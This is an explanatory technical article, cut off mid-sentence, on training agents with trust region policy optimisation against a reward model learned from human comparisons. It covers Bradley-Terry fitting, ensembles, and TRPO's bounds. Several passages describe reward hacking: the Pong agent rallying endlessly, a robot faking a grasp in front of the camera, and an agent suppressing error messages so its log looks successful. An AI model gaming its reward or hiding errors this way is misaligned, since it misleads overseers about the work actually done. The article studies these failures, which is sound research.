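# Trust region policy optimisation with a learned reward model, and how it exploits the model's errors

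## Background: training an agent on a reward learned from human choices

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and, after each action, receives a number called the reward that rates the current situation. It then changes its behaviour to collect higher rewards. Ordinarily a programmer writes the rule that computes the reward, but this is difficult for many tasks because people can recognise a good result without being able to define it in a formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people instead look at pairs of behaviours and choose the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on the network's scores.

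In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that this works for agents built from deep neural networks. They trained simulated robots with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in any one update. The limit makes training steadier but doesn't correct errors in the reward model, and a reward model fitted to several hundred human choices will contain some. An agent trained on it can learn behaviour that earns a high predicted reward but that its trainers never wanted. Chatbot developers face the same problem because they also train on learned reward models, mostly with TRPO's successors.

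### The terms, on a one-legged robot

*Hopper*, a page in the documentation for Gymnasium's simulated test tasks, describes a flat, one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, which moves by applying torques at three hinges. In the current version, the agent receives 11 numbers at every time step and returns three, and an episode ends after at most 1,000 steps. The usual goal is to hop to the right, but suppose the goal is a backflip instead.

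The policy is the rule that turns the 11 numbers into torques. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introductory course on reinforcement learning, explains that a robot's policy is usually a neural network that outputs the centre of a bell curve for each action. The program then draws the action at random from that curve. Training changes the network's weights, which moves the curves. A policy of this kind is therefore a set of probabilities for the possible torques in each state.

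A trajectory is the record of a run, state and action in turn: $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. A clip is a short piece of a trajectory for a human judge to look at. If every step $t$ carries a reward $r_t$, the return is the total over the trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues set it to 0.995 for their robots, so a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37 percent of the same reward now, and one 1,000 steps away for less than 1 percent. The algorithm tries to raise the expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories that the policy produces. Hopper can therefore learn to crouch even though crouching may earn nothing by itself, because the return also includes the large reward for the flip that follows.

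The last term is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over actions it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

with an integral in place of the sum when the actions are continuous, as torques are. It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree everywhere and large when $Q$ gives little probability to actions that are common under $P$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value. Take one of Hopper's hinges and two bell curves of equal width. If their centres lie one standard deviation apart, the divergence is 0.5; if they lie a tenth of a standard deviation apart, it is 0.005. TRPO puts a ceiling on the divergence between the policy before an update and the policy after it. This ceiling, the step constraint, applies to one update at a time.

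### Three processes at once

In the 2017 experiments, the policy acted in a simulator, and TRPO updated it to raise the predicted reward. Meanwhile, a program picked pairs of clips from the policy's trajectories and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, marked a tie, or said the two couldn't be compared, in which case the pair was left out of the database. A third process kept refitting the reward model to the choices collected so far, so that the clip with the higher total predicted reward was probably the one people preferred. Robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, and the contractors who made most of the comparisons took an average of three to five seconds on each.

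All of this runs at the same time because people can only compare behaviour that the policy already produces. In Hopper, an untrained policy makes the robot topple over, so the earliest comparisons are only between better and worse ways of toppling. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their robot comparisons at that stage. As the policy improves, jumps and half-turns appear in the clips, and people's choices start to provide information about flips.

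The reward keeps changing while the policy trains on it, so the researchers favoured policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters to raise the expected return and had worked with changing rewards before. They used TRPO for the robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C), which has no step constraint, for a set of Atari video games. Later discussions of reward models draw on both the robot and Atari results, but the Atari results did not come from TRPO.

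### Nine hundred comparisons

Hopper, a simulated robot, learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy meanwhile went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Each comparison used two clips of 1.5 seconds, so people saw at most 45 minutes of footage, roughly 1 percent of what the robot did, and the reward model alone scored the rest.

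The researchers also wrote a reward for backflips by hand, which took two hours. Their formula multiplies the speed of the backward roll by a factor that grows with height, with backward motion, and with a term that combines the robot's actions and its velocities. The robot flipped, but OpenAI found the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from an hour of human choices between clips.

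The backflip is fairly thin evidence, because the researchers judged it themselves and, since a backflip has no official score, a video is the only evidence of success. Firmer numbers come from eight standard robot tasks in which the experimenters knew the true reward but hid it from the agent. With 700 comparisons and TRPO, agents nearly matched those trained directly on the true reward, but trained less stably.

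Earlier methods had already learned from preferences. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) inferred a target policy from comparisons of short clips that began in the same state, using a program in place of the human expert. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) used rankings of whole demonstrations and reached a competent policy on two small test problems after a couple of dozen rankings. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) added a model of the user's mistakes. The last two methods scored behaviour with a linear formula.

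Christiano and colleagues replaced it with a neural network, moved to robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and used judges who knew nothing about the algorithm. They also kept the clips short. They estimated that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as in the Akrour experiments, using less than ten times as much human time.

### From TRPO to PPO and the group-based variants

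TRPO is now seldom used to train language models. Its updates need second-order information, meaning the curvature of a function as well as its slope, and *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) calls such methods computationally prohibitive at scale. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits updates more crudely. It takes the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one, and stops rewarding further movement in the same direction once an update has pushed that ratio out of a narrow band around 1. PPO became dominant for both robot control and language models, according to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026). Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from 2024, has the same clipping design, according to *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026), but does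 without the extra network that PPO trains to estimate how good a state is. Instead, it samples several answers to one prompt and compares each with the group's average. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as a new mainstream. Two of those variants appear in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026): GSPO, which applies the ratio to a whole answer rather than to each word fragment, and DAPO, which makes the band asymmetric. All of these methods still limit how far the policy moves in each step, but more loosely than TRPO does. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that PPO's clipping acts on a noisy, single-sample estimate of how far the policy has moved.

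Language model training often includes another limit, which was not used for the 2017 robots. In its account of GRPO, *ETR* (2026) distinguishes clipping, which limits the step away from the previous policy, from a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a fixed reference model. The penalty counts against the predicted reward and grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, however small the individual steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), explains that the penalty is used because a policy that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses in the reward model without any real improvement.

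### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation, or reward hacking, occurs when predicted reward rises because of the reward model's errors while the true reward stalls or falls. The true reward measures what people want, and nobody can calculate it outside simulated tests. Suppose none of the 900 comparisons had shown Hopper spinning on its torso close to the ground. The reward model would still score that motion, and might score it highly because the body turns backwards as it does in a good flip. TRPO would then move the policy in small steps towards spinning on the ground.

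*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a similar problem in the video game Pong, with agents trained using A2C. When people stopped giving comparisons early in training, the reward model had to estimate rewards for situations that nobody had judged, and its estimates could be too high. One agent ended up hitting the ball back and forth without winning or losing a point.

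The true reward often rises for a while and then falls. Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher predicted reward stops bringing a higher true reward. In the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model keeps getting more accurate on its training data while doing worse on other data.

A policy can perform badly without exploiting the reward model's errors if it fails to raise the predicted reward. In the racing game Enduro, random exploration rarely gets the agent past another car, and Christiano and colleagues found the game hard to learn with A2C even when a program supplied comparisons that matched the game's reward exactly. In such cases the curve of predicted reward stays flat, which rules out exploitation because the agent never finds behaviour that the reward model scores highly.

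Judges also make mistakes. In another game, Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human comparisons, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing. Wrong choices make the reward model less accurate, which may only slow learning. The policy exploits these errors when it gains predicted reward from them. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead held its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. In such a case, a reward model can match the judges' choices and still be wrong about the task.

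Human judges may also want something other than a high benchmark score. For Ant, a walking robot trained with TRPO, the contractors had instructions to prefer an upright body over speed. This difference helped, as their comparisons led to clearly higher benchmark reward than comparisons computed from that reward. In a separate Enduro experiment, the researchers chose clips in which the car stayed level with the traffic, and after about 1,300 comparisons the agent drove that way much of the time. Such driving would score poorly because the game gives points for overtaking, but it is what the judges wanted. A falling benchmark score is therefore evidence of exploitation only when the benchmark measures the actual goal.

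The causes are harder to separate in language models, because there is no hidden true reward to check against. Lambert lists a reward model's inability to fit the preferences, its overfitting to them, and errors in training the policy as possible causes of the faults in early chat models. Which of these were responsible is, in Lambert's view, still an open question.

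## How the reward model is fitted to comparisons

A policy exploits errors in the reward model, and those errors arise when the model is fitted to people's choices. In 2017, the model for each standard robot task was fitted to only 700 pairs of clips, each judged once. From these comparisons, a small neural network had to learn to score every time step of every trajectory.

### From clips to labels

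The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, which was 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task. Christiano and colleagues chose this length based on how long people took to answer. With very short clips, people needed a while to understand the situation. With longer ones, the answer time grew roughly in line with clip length, and the researchers tried to pick the shortest clip for which this held. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame.

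The two clips in a pair usually began in different situations, so one might show Hopper in mid-air and the other show it lying on the ground. Judges had written instructions to pick the clip in which better things happen, and to consider only what they saw in it. For Hopper's standard task, they were to compare the rightward movement of the robot's centre first, then use height to decide if the clips were roughly tied.

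The database stored each usable answer as a pair of weights, $\mu$: $(1, 0)$ if the judge preferred the first clip, $(0, 1)$ if the judge preferred the second and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. It excluded pairs of clips that a judge marked "can't tell", so situations that people find hard to judge contribute less to the fit than clear ones, although the policy may visit them just as often.

### The formula and the loss

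The network takes the observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$ at one time step and returns one number, the predicted reward $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$. No judge ever supplies a value for that number. The fit instead adds up the predicted rewards over each clip, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, and turns the two sums into a probability that a judge prefers the first:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

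This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to get scores from paired comparisons. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3.0 for the first clip and 2.0 for the second. The formula gives $e^3/(e^3 + e^2) = 1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.731$. Sums of 103.0 and 102.0 would give the same result, because only the difference between the sums matters.

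People also make mistakes that don't depend on how close the clips are. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a judge answers at random 10 percent of the time. Half of those random answers favour the first clip, so the probability in the example becomes $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708$.

Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the answer that the judge actually chose:

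$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \Big( \mu_{i,1} \log p_i + \mu_{i,2} \log (1 - p_i) \Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the corrected probability that the judge prefers the first clip of pair $i$, and $\mu_{i,1}$ and $\mu_{i,2}$ are the two weights stored for the answer.

If the judge picks the first clip, the example contributes $-\log 0.708 = 0.345$. If the judge picks the second, it contributes $-\log 0.292 = 1.231$, and a tie costs the average of the two, 0.788. The assumption about random answers makes the most difference when a judge flatly contradicts the network:

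| Difference between the sums | Probability from the formula | With 10% random answers | Loss if the judge picks the other clip, formula alone | The same loss with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 1.313 | 1.231 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.944 | 5.007 | 2.882 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.94996 | 10.000 | 2.995 |

With the formula alone, a single slip of the finger could add as much to the loss as dozens of correct answers and pull the reward model towards the mistake. With the correction, the loss from one answer never exceeds about 3. The assumption that 10 percent of answers are random seems reasonable. It implies that about 5 percent are wrong even in clear cases, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of human answers. That paper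 fits its reward models in the same way but trains the agent with a variant of DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action and has no step constraint.

Each answer pushes the predicted rewards for all steps of a clip up or down equally. In the example, if the judge agrees, raising the first clip's sum by a small amount lowers the loss by about a quarter of that amount, whichever step the increase comes from. The predicted reward for a moment of standing still is therefore pushed up as much as the reward for the take-off. The model can learn different rewards for the two only from other clips that contain one without the other.

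A reward model can be useful even when its loss is high. In the racing game Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues found a loss more than four times the lowest possible value, yet the agent learned to play well. The game awards points continuously, so two nearly identical clips could differ by a single point, and the program answering in place of a human would prefer the higher-scoring one. The reward model missed many of these small differences but detected important events, such as crashes.

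### Whether people add up rewards

The formula assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this looks wrong. In one clip, a car races towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, a car that was about to crash ends up with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

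Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. For a clip from state $s_0$ to state $s_k$, when actions have predictable results, it is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big( \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_k) \Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the return that an ideal policy would still collect from state $s$. The car heading for the wall starts safe and ends in a hopeless position, so its regret is large. When Knox and colleagues collected choices from online workers in a grid world with roads, coins and obstacles, regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did, and the resulting policies were better too. Their human data come from one small task in which every action had a predictable result. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) still describes summed reward as the dominant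 assumption, while arguing that regret fits people better. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) has a simpler alternative, which adds to the sum the value that a judge expects after the clip ends.

The 2017 instructions told judges to decide only on what they witnessed, which pushed them towards judging by the sum of the rewards at each step. But judges can see that a robot leaning far forward is about to fall. If they mark it down for that, the fit assigns the penalty for the fall to the frames before it, and the learned reward no longer measures only what happens at each step.

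### Three networks and an adjustable penalty

The reward model for the robot tasks had two layers of 64 units. For Hopper it took 14 inputs (11 observations and three torques), giving it about 5,200 weights. Several hundred answers can't determine that many weights, so very different networks can fit all the answers.

Christiano and colleagues trained three networks, each on a training set drawn at random with replacement from the database, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. They also held back a fraction $1/e$ of the data, about 37 percent (258 of 700 comparisons, for example), to test each network's predictions on answers it hadn't trained on.

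The researchers used the held-back answers to adjust a penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularisation, which keeps the network's output from changing sharply to fit individual answers. They kept the loss on held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. In the version that Ibarz and colleagues describe, the penalty grows when the held-back loss is more than 50 percent above the training loss, a sign that the network is memorising its training answers. It shrinks when the difference is below 10 percent, which leaves the network freer to fit detail. Because the held-back comparisons show the same kinds of behaviour as the training ones, a network can stay within this range and still score unfamiliar behaviour badly.

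The program then normalised each network's output separately and averaged the results to get the predicted reward. Comparisons do little to fix a network's zero point or scale, so without normalisation the network that produced the largest numbers would dominate the average. Some later work uses ensembles of this kind as a defence against exploitation, but in 2017 the program also used its ensemble to choose which clips people would see.

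### Which clips people saw, and when

The program drew ten candidate pairs of clips for every pair it showed to a judge. Each network predicted which clip the judge would prefer, and the program kept the pairs whose predictions varied most across the networks. Suppose the three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for another. The variances are 0.107 and 0.007, so the first pair goes to the judge.

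Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons of clips on which their three reward networks disagreed, reasoning that an answer is most useful there. They called this a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be before asking for it. Selecting by disagreement made results worse on some tasks, and it misses any error that all three networks share. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble and picked clips at random, because selecting by disagreement had not improved results on Atari and had slowed the updates.

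After collecting the first 175 of 700 robot labels from an untrained policy, the program asked for labels at a rate that fell with the number of frames $T$ that the agent had experienced:

$$\text{rate}(T) \propto \frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

At 2 million frames the labelling rate is half of what it was at the start, and at 18 million frames it is a tenth. This schedule provides a usable reward model early on and saves some labels for the states that the policy reaches later. The first 2 million frames get as many labels as the next 4 million, and as many as the 8 million after those. A trained policy therefore gets fewer labels per frame than an untrained one, although it is better at finding behaviour with a high predicted reward. Human contractors followed the schedule only approximately because they worked at uneven rates. One of them departed from it while labelling Hopper,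 and the researchers blamed this for the robot's irregular progress.

### A constant added to every step

Even unlimited comparisons would leave some properties of the reward undetermined. The simplest is an additive constant. Adding 5 to the predicted reward of every step raises the sum for each 30-step clip by 150, so the difference between the two sums and the preference probability stay the same. Liu and colleagues make the same point about language models, where people usually compare whole answers: the data identify only differences in reward, so one has to fix a zero point by convention or read the scores as purely relative.

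Adding a constant to every step's reward is harmless if every episode has the same length, because it adds the same amount to every return. It can reverse the task if the agent's behaviour affects when an episode ends. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes it +1, and the best policy then avoids the goal for as long as it can. Both reward functions fit people's choices equally well under the summed-reward formula. The regret formula can distinguish them because the constant changes which actions are best.

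Episodes in the usual Hopper task vary in length because they end when the robot falls. Early endings give away information about the task, so Christiano and colleagues replaced them in the robot tasks with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from comparisons. Knox and colleagues suggest that fixed-length episodes may be common partly because of the problem with constants. Ibarz and colleagues made a similar change on Atari, but it kept their agent from learning to come up for air in the submarine game Seaquest. The small penalty for ending a game mattered less than the extra time for shooting.

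### Scale

Doubling every reward changes the probabilities, so comparisons can in principle determine the scale of the rewards, but the result depends on the assumed pattern of judges' mistakes. If judges choose the first clip 73.1 percent of the time, the formula gives a difference of 1.0 between the two clips' summed rewards. More careful or more careless judges would choose it at a different rate, and the formula would then give a different value for the same pair of clips.

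Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited comparisons would determine about the reward. They found that people who make mistakes are more informative than people who never do, provided the mistakes follow the formula exactly. The frequency of each choice then shows how much the two clips differ in reward, whereas perfect choices show only which clip is better.

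Knowing the order of preference among outcomes isn't enough to choose the best action when an action's outcome is uncertain. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to earn a prize or −10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, and −0.5 if it is 9. In both cases, error-free judges shown the outcomes one at a time prefer winning to safety and safety to losing, so their answers can't be used to decide whether to gamble.

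Longer clips can recover some of this information. In the task Reacher, a robot arm should keep its tip near a red dot. Under the 2017 instructions, a clip in which the tip is near the dot for a while and far from it for a while ranks below one in which it stays at an intermediate distance. To match that ranking, the predicted reward has to fall with distance, and fall faster as the tip gets farther away. But Ibarz and colleagues note that comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 and 100, and that the reward model can learn the difference only if it happens to get pairs that link the two through intermediate rewards.

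The 2017 program then normalised the robots' predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, which discarded their overall scale. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, although Ibarz and colleagues found training very sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Normalising doesn't correct errors in the rewards' relative sizes, such as when the reward model gives a high jump ten times the reward of a clean landing but people would give it only twice as much.

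### Credit within a clip

People judge whole clips, so fitting the reward model means dividing the credit among the steps. Suppose Hopper crouches and then jumps, and every clip that shows one also shows the other. Rewards of 0 for the crouch and 1 for the jump give each clip the same total as rewards of 1 and 0, or 5 and −4, so the comparisons can't distinguish between them. If the program also showed people a clip that began after the crouch, their judgements would help to separate these possibilities.

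One way of moving credit is known to be harmless. Potential shaping assigns an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ into

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The added terms cancel over a trajectory except at its two ends, so the best policy stays the same. For Hopper, these terms would be a bonus for going into the crouch and a matching penalty for leaving it, whether the robot jumps or just straightens up. If no clip shows the robot straightening up without a jump, the data doesn't force the fitted network to penalise that movement. The policy could then collect the bonus repeatedly by bobbing up and down.

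Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward except for harmless shaping and the rewards for unreachable transitions, provided that people's mistakes follow the formula. If people compared pieces of every length, down to single steps, the comparisons would determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The robot clips of 2017 fall between these two cases because their length was fixed for each task. Skalse and colleagues left limits on clip length to future work.

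On Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues found that predicted reward generally matched the game's own score better over 1,000 steps than over 25. They concluded that the reward model's poor timing over short stretches left it open to exploitation in some games.

### What judges cannot see

The standard robot tasks subtract a penalty for large torques. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty from the rewards they tested against because torques aren't directly visible in a video. But the reward model still took torques as inputs, so it could learn to reward them because of a chance pattern in a few hundred clips, and no judge would notice.

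*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) has a general theorem for this situation. Suppose a judge sees only part of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. Let $G$ be the true return of each possible sequence of states, and let $\mathbf{B}$ be the table of the judge's beliefs, which gives the probability of each sequence for everything the judge might observe. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the returns that the judge expects, then another return function $\tilde G$ explains all of them exactly when

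$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad \mathbf{B} G' = 0$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ must itself come from some reward function. The condition $\mathbf{B}G' = 0$ says that the change averages out to zero for everything the judge might see. Take two runs that look identical and that the judge considers equally likely. Raise the return of one by 5 and lower that of the other by 5, and every choice stays the same, even though the change may make a different policy the best one. Potential shaping can't do that.

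The paper's example is an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages, and a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not it does. People who choose by the log therefore can't value the two cases differently, and a policy may gain by looking better than it is. The theorem makes the generous assumption that the designers know exactly what the judge believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) adds that even a judge who sees everything may be unable to work out the features that matter.

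### States that no clip shows

For states that nobody has judged, the predicted reward depends on the shape of the network and on how training sets its weights.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. They proved that outside the range of the training data, a two-layer network's output quickly approaches a straight line in any direction away from the origin. The proof covers only infinitely wide networks trained with squared loss, but in experiments with networks of ordinary size and various depths, straight lines also fitted the outputs almost perfectly.

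The theorem by Xu and colleagues doesn't cover the 2017 robot network, which was narrow, trained with cross-entropy, and used leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative inputs instead of removing them. A weaker argument does apply. The network is made of finitely many linear pieces, so its output must eventually follow a straight line as the input moves outwards in any fixed direction. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this argument concerns what such a network can represent, while the theorem concerns what training arrives at. The weaker argument also doesn't determine how soon the straight part begins.

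Suppose the clips show Hopper spinning backwards at up to 6 radians per second, and near that speed the predicted reward rises by 0.2 for each extra radian per second. If the slope stays the same at higher speeds, the network predicts 1.2 more reward at 12 radians per second than at 6. A judge might consider the faster spin useless because the robot couldn't land it.

Even the simple true rewards of the standard robot tasks don't fit this pattern of extrapolation. They are quadratic in the network's inputs, and Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks could not extrapolate quadratic functions. The networks did extrapolate linear functions correctly, but only when the training data covered all directions. Holding even one input constant caused large errors.

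The ensemble may not reveal the reward model's errors on unfamiliar states. Rocha and colleagues tested an ensemble on points far from its training data and found it confidently wrong. Their target was a mathematical wave pattern, so the result may not carry over to reward models. If it does, the 2017 rule for choosing clips, which favours pairs on which the networks disagree, would miss the pairs that most need a human comparison. In either case, the rule can choose only from clips the policy has already produced, so a wrong score for a new state remains at least until the policy reaches that state.

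## How TRPO updates the policy

Once a reward model scores every step, training the policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. TRPO predates the 2017 robot experiments, and its derivation doesn't depend on where the rewards come from. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) starts from an exact formula for the return of a new policy. It replaces the part that is hard to compute with an approximation, then works out how far the policy can move before the approximation becomes unreliable.

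### From advantages to a surrogate objective

The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy $\pi$. The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected gain over that value from taking action $a$ first and then following $\pi$. If Hopper's expected return from a crouch is 40, but 43 if it pushes off hard at once, the hard push has an advantage of 3. In every state, the advantage averages to zero over actions drawn from $\pi$.

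Schulman and colleagues took their starting formula from Kakade and Langford (2002). It gives the expected return $J$ of any other policy $\pi'$ in terms of the old policy's advantages:

$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a|s)\, A_\pi(s,a)$$

Here $\rho_{\pi'}$ is the visitation distribution, which measures how often the new policy reaches each state, with later visits counting for less. It sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 200 when $\gamma = 0.995$. The formula holds because each advantage can be written as the reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Along a trajectory, all these values cancel except the first, leaving the new policy's return minus the old one's.

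A program can't use the formula directly, because it would have to run every candidate policy to find out which states that policy visits. The surrogate objective uses the old policy's states instead:

$$L_\pi(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_\pi(s) \sum_a \pi'(a|s)\, A_\pi(s,a)$$

At $\pi' = \pi$ the surrogate equals the expected return and has the same slope. A small enough step that raises the surrogate therefore also raises the expected return, but the slope does not determine how small the step has to be.

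Suppose Hopper can lean forward for a reward of 1.5 or stand still for no reward. While leaning, it may apply a careless torque and fall, which adds a reward of −10. The old policy leans 10 percent of the time and is careless in 10 percent of those cases, so its expected return is $0.1 \times (1.5 - 1) = 0.05$. An update raises the chance of leaning to 50 percent and, as a side effect, the chance of carelessness while leaning to 15 percent. The surrogate rises to 0.20, but the actual return drops to $0.5 \times (1.5 - 1.5) = 0$. The surrogate is too high because it weights the extra carelessness by the old policy's 10 percent chance of leaning.

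### A lower bound and its penalty

Kakade and Langford had already found safe step sizes for their method, conservative policy iteration, which follows the old policy most of the time and a greedier one with a small probability $\alpha$. The return then falls short of the surrogate by at most an amount proportional to $\alpha^2$. Such mixtures are unwieldy in practice, so Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any pair of stochastic policies.

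One of their proofs runs both policies with the same random numbers, so that at each step they choose different actions with a probability of at most $\alpha$. Until they first differ, they are in the same state, and the surrogate accounts correctly for the first difference. It can go wrong only when they differ again, which is why the error is proportional to $\alpha^2$. Because $\alpha^2$ is never larger than the KL divergence, the return has a lower bound:

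$$J(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s) \,\|\, \pi'(\cdot|s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

A program that maximised the right-hand side at every update would never make the policy worse. Leaving the policy unchanged makes the right-hand side equal to $J(\pi)$, so its maximum is at least $J(\pi)$. The new policy's return is at least as high as that maximum. This reasoning relies on exact advantages, but a real program has only estimates.

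In practice, $C$ is so large that the steps would be tiny. Schulman and colleagues therefore dropped the penalty and set a ceiling $\delta$ on the KL divergence. A separate ceiling for every state is impractical, so they limited the average over the states that the old policy visits:

$$\max_{\pi'} L_\pi(\pi') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi}\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot|s) \,\|\, \pi'(\cdot|s)) \big] \le \delta$$

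TRPO's step constraint limits only the average divergence between the old and new policies across visited states, so the policy can change a great deal in states it seldom visits. A divergence of 5 in a state that accounts for one in a thousand visits adds only 0.005 to the average.

### The guarantee at practical step sizes

The 2017 robot experiments used $\gamma = 0.995$, and the 2015 paper set $\delta$ to 0.01. With these numbers,

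$$C = \frac{4 \times 0.995}{0.005^2}\,\varepsilon = 159{,}200\,\varepsilon$$

so a KL divergence of 0.01 incurs a penalty of about 1,590$\varepsilon$.

The surrogate can't rise by nearly that much. In a single state, the new policy's average advantage is at most $2\alpha\varepsilon$, and Pinsker's inequality limits $\alpha$ to the square root of half the KL divergence. Here that limit is $\sqrt{0.005} = 0.071$, so the gain is at most 0.14$\varepsilon$ per state, or about 28$\varepsilon$ over the 200 discounted visits. The lower bound on the new policy's return is therefore more than 1,500$\varepsilon$ below the old return, even for the best possible update.

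If, for example, every reward lies between −1 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, returns lie between −200 and 200. No update could lower the return by more than 400, so a guarantee that it won't fall by more than 1,500 rules nothing out. This is true even for the predicted reward that TRPO is raising, regardless of how well it matches the true reward.

Smaller steps shrink the penalty faster than the possible gain. In this table, gains and penalties are multiples of $\varepsilon$, and the second column assumes that the update moves only one hinge's bell curve without changing its width:

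| KL divergence | Shift of the bell curve, in standard deviations | Largest possible gain in the surrogate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.141 | 28.3 | 1,592 |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 8.9 | 159 |
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 2.8 | 15.9 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0045 | 0.89 | 1.59 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0014 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The penalty is smaller than the largest possible gain only when the divergence is below about 0.000003, roughly 1/3,200 of the 2015 limit. With updates that small, 200 of them, as in the 2015 Hopper runs, would shift the bell curve by at most half a standard deviation.

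The bound is loose, which is part of the problem. The second-to-last line of the 2015 proof is tighter, but it still gives a possible error of about 53$\varepsilon$ for a divergence of 0.01 in every state, nearly twice the largest possible gain. Two policies that differ on 7 percent of steps will typically choose different actions within the first 14 or so steps, while rewards hundreds of steps away still count towards the return.

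Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, later proved a bound for the average KL divergence, the quantity that TRPO actually limits. For an exact solution of the constrained problem, the loss from one update is at most

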